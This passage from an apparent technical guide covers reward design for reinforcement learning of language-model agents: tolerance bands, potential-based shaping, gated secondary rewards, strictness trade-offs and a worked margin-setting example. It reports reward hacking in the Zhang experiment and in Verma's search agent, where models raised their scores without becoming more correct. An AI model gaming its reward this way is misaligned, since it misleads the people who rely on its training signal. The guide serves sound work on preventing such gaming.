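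The guide also recommends testing the gate at its boundary, with valid answers in unusual forms and near misses that the gate must reject. For the rerun, one near miss would be the accuracy from a common mistake, such as fitting the model on the wrong subset of the data. If that mistake gives 0.8461, a band of 0.001 excludes it by only 0.0001, and a different seed could bring the result inside the band.

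### Extra reward that leaves the goal alone

Some extra rewards never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential $\Psi(s)$, a number that describes how promising each state $s$ is, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent earns the increase when it reaches a more promising state and pays it back if it retreats. Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

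$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t)\big] = \Psi(s_T) - \Psi(s_0).$$

For tasks that end, the guarantee requires a potential of 0 at the end, so the shaping rewards total $-\Psi(s_0)$, with or without discounting. The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

Suppose the agent that must report 0.8472 has a potential of 0 at the start, 0.3 once it has found the data and 0.6 once it has fitted the right model. An attempt that does both and then reports 0.8470 earns 0.3, 0.3 and then −0.6, for a total of 0, the same as an attempt that immediately reports a random word.

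A tolerance band doesn't have this guarantee, because its reward for the final result is never subtracted later. To write it as potential-based shaping, the designer would have to give different end states different potentials. The total would then be closeness at the end minus closeness at the start. The starting closeness is the same for every rollout on the task, so it cancels when rollouts are compared within the group, leaving an ordinary graded gate.

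The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping useless for standard GRPO. If each rollout gets one reward for the whole attempt, correct shaping subtracts $\Psi(s_0)$ from every reward in the group, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

Crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it still leaves the objective flat when $p$ is close to 0. After step $t$, the shaped rewards add up to $R - \Psi(s_t)$, where $R$ is the gate's reward at the end. $\Psi(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the action the policy is about to take, so it acts as a baseline. Methods that learn a value function, or look only a few steps ahead, can benefit more from shaping because the extra reward arrives sooner.

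### Holding secondary terms back until the answer is right

Another reply to the case for strictness is to keep the exact gate on the main result and count other reward terms only if that result passes. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *From Outcomes to Strategies*. Their policy writes a short strategy before its solution, and a separate model scores the strategy without seeing the solution. The strategy score counts towards the reward only if the final answer is correct.

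| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy on four tests |
| --- | --- |
| Correctness and format | 58.37% |
| Strategy score added, without the gate | 59.25% |
| Strategy score added, with the gate | 60.24% |

The version without the gate peaked in accuracy in the second of three epochs (passes through the training problems) and got worse in the third. The gated version did not have this decline. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as reward hacking, in which the policy learned to write strategies that scored well but didn't lead to correct answers.

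The evidence is suggestive but thin. The largest gap on any one test was 2 points on AIME 2024, which is 6 of 300 sampled answers. Sampling each problem ten times measures the noise in the evaluation, but not how much the result would change in a second training run. Removing the normalization of strategy scores within each group lowered the average by almost as much as removing the gate did and also led to trouble in the third epoch, so a late decline is not specific to removing the gate.

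Because Zhang and colleagues normalize the strategy scores to a mean of 0 before multiplying by correctness, a correct answer with a below-average strategy gets a negative strategy term, while a wrong answer gets 0. In a group of eight, the lowest possible normalized score is −2.65, so a correct answer could earn less than a wrong one in the same format if the strategy term had more than about 38% of the weight of correctness.

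Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more severe failure. Before adding the F1 gate discussed earlier, which multiplies the side terms, Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of correctness, use of evidence and penalties for wasted or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at about step 1,300. Doubling the maximum response length did not prevent another collapse.

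These accuracy figures should be read with some caution. Two later evaluations of one model, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and that unexplained gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The collapse itself is harder to attribute to measurement error.

Verma fixed the reward by multiplying the side terms by $\text{F1} \times \text{sigmoid}(\text{F1})$, and describes this gate as near zero for wrong answers. The values show how far it closes:

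| F1 | Gate | Share of the gate's maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 100% |

The sigmoid changes only from 0.50 to 0.73 over this range, so the gate is nearly proportional to F1 and closes completely only when F1 is 0. A wrong answer that shares a few words with the reference can have an F1 of 0.3 and still receive about a quarter of the available side reward. A steeper function would withhold more of the reward. For example, the fourth power of F1 is 0.008 when F1 is 0.3 and 0.06 when F1 is 0.5.

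A smooth gate is useful because it gives different rewards to answers of different quality. Verma argues for one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but the policy-gradient formula doesn't use the reward's derivative, so this isn't a reason to avoid a hard gate.

Like other multiplying gates, this one stalls training if correctness is close to 0 on almost every rollout, as Verma warns. The side terms seem to matter for the search agent. A run with F1 as its only reward collapsed into repeated tool calls, while the run with side terms and no gate did not collapse but did worse than the gated one.

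### Stricter criteria learn more slowly and end more accurate

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, analyse strictness in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A student network makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, and a teacher network defines the correct answers, which the student never sees. For this analysis, the student makes 13 decisions per episode and receives a reward at the end only if at least $n$ of them were correct.

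A lower $n$ made the student learn faster at first but end with lower accuracy. Early in training, a lenient criterion gives the student more successes to learn from, but later it keeps rewarding episodes that contain mistakes, which reinforces those mistakes along with the correct decisions.

Patel and colleagues don't use groups, but the same trade-off appears if eight independent episodes form a GRPO group:

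| Accuracy per decision | Passes: all 13 correct | Passes: at least 10 correct | Zero-variance groups: all 13 | Zero-variance groups: at least 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.01% | 4.6% | 99.9% | 69% |
| 90% | 25% | 97% | 10% | 76% |

At 50% accuracy, the lenient gate is much better because almost nothing passes the strict one. At 90%, the strict gate gives a useful mixture of passes and failures, while the lenient one passes nearly everything.

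The researchers also tested the trade-off in a modified version of Bossfight, a video game in which the agent moves left or right to avoid projectiles. The agent couldn't defeat the enemy and earned a reward only for surviving 100 time steps. Some agents had one life in training and others had four, but the researchers evaluated them all with one life. Over ten repetitions, the agents that trained with one life learned more slowly but eventually overtook those with four. The one-life agents' networks also gave more weight to dodging projectiles.

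A second experiment used Pong, where agents had to keep returning the ball for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps to earn a reward. Longer targets slowed learning, as expected. Later in training, agents were improving faster with a target of 70 than with 50, and faster with 50 than with 30. But agents with a target of 90 never overtook the others, and training ended before performance levelled off. The Pong results therefore support the claim about speed but only part of the claim about final accuracy.

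The theory also supports a gradual increase in difficulty. Patel and colleagues calculated which episode length would improve the student most at each point in training when a reward requires every decision to be correct, and found that the best length grew as the student improved. This schedule adds decisions rather than lowering the tolerance for mistakes, but either change makes a reward harder to earn.

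Penalizing failure can also speed up early learning. In the same model, a small penalty helped the student leave its initial plateau, but a large one could trap it at low accuracy. This fits the mixed results of methods that keep the strict gate and penalize groups in which every rollout fails.

The model only partly applies to tolerance bands. Each of its decisions is right or wrong, so a stricter criterion always removes real mistakes, but in a noisy measurement some of the remaining error is luck. Narrowing the band helps as long as it removes results from worse work. In the transit study, for example, a 10-minute band gave more accurate predictions than a 30-minute one. Once the band is narrower than the noise, it mostly separates lucky runs from unlucky ones.

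### Setting and tightening the margin

The evidence favours starting with a margin wide enough for the policy to pass sometimes, then narrowing it as the policy improves. The steps below explain how to do this when the result is noisy.

| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Repeat the reference and the untouched task to measure the noise | Reasoning, in line with the advice from NVIDIA on expected precision |
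| 2. Set $\delta$ above the noise and below the distance to the inaction result | Reasoning |
| 3. Check pass rates and the variation within groups on pilot rollouts | Evidence that uniform groups waste rollouts; *Magistral* filters problems with pilot attempts but doesn't test the effect |
| 4. Narrow $\delta$ as the pass rate rises | Theory and the Bossfight experiment for the trade-off; reasoning for when to switch |
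| 5. Evaluate with the strict criterion throughout | Evidence from *Agnostics* and Verma, where strict tests exposed a misleading reward |

Suppose an agent has to repair a training script, and the environment runs the repaired script and measures the resulting classifier's accuracy. The designer runs the reference script and the unrepaired script ten times each, with different seeds. The reference script averages 84.7% and the unrepaired script averages 81.0%, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 0.55 points.

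The distance $D$ between the two averages is 3.7 points. With an allowance of three standard deviations on each side, the safe-band condition requires $\delta$ to be between 0.9 and 2.8. If the standard deviation is actually 0.55, the range shrinks to between 1.65 and 2.05. A starting value of $\delta = 2.0$ falls within both ranges. Because higher accuracy is welcome here, the gate accepts any result of at least 82.7%.

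Next, the designer samples 64 pilot rollouts. Of these, 11 crash, 41 leave the accuracy near 81%, nine reach between 82.7% and 83.8%, and three reach 83.8% or more. A margin of 2.0 therefore passes 12 of the 64, or 19%, and about 19% of groups of eight would have zero variance. A margin of 0.9 passes only three, or 5%, which raises the share of zero-variance groups to about 68%. Three passes are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large enough to favour starting at 2.0.

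A designer with many tasks should look at each task's pass rate rather than the average. Mistral's researchers sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removed problems that the model never solved or solved too often. They then repeated the process with a stronger model, because filtering with only the first would have discarded hard but solvable problems. They also removed problems where most attempts gave the same answer but it differed from the reference answer, since the reference was probably wrong.

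The designer can also read the nine pilot rollouts that pass only the wider gate. If the agent fixed part of the bug, the partial success is worth rewarding. If it left the bug alone and trained for longer, the wider margin rewards a workaround, and the gate needs another condition, such as a fixed training budget. If hardly any rollout passes even the widest safe margin, a graded reward inside the safe range or a set of easier tasks is a better choice than a wider margin, which would start rewarding inaction.

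Suppose that after some training, 80% of rollouts pass at a margin of 2.0 and 40% would pass at 0.9. The designer can calculate the second figure without new rollouts if the environment has logged accuracies as well as passes. About 17% of groups have zero reward variance under the wider margin, compared with 2% under the narrower one, so the designer should switch to the narrower margin. GRPO adapts immediately because it computes its baseline from the current group. PPO's value function would predict the old pass rate for a while, which would make many attempts look worse than they were.

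The margin should be no smaller than 0.9 unless the designer can reduce the noise. At 0.3, a repair as good as the reference would fail about 16% of the time by chance. Averaging nine runs of each repaired script would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and justify a margin of 0.3, but it would take nine times the compute.

Evaluation uses the 0.9 margin from the beginning, on scripts the agent didn't train on. This is the narrowest margin that reliably accepts good work, since exact equality would fail almost every correct repair. Keeping it fixed also makes progress easier to track. When the training margin narrows from 2.0 to 0.9, the training pass rate immediately drops from 80% to 40% although the policy hasn't changed, while the evaluation score stays the same. If the training pass rate climbs and the evaluation score doesn't, the policy is probably settling at the edge of the wider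 margin, and the designer should narrow it sooner.
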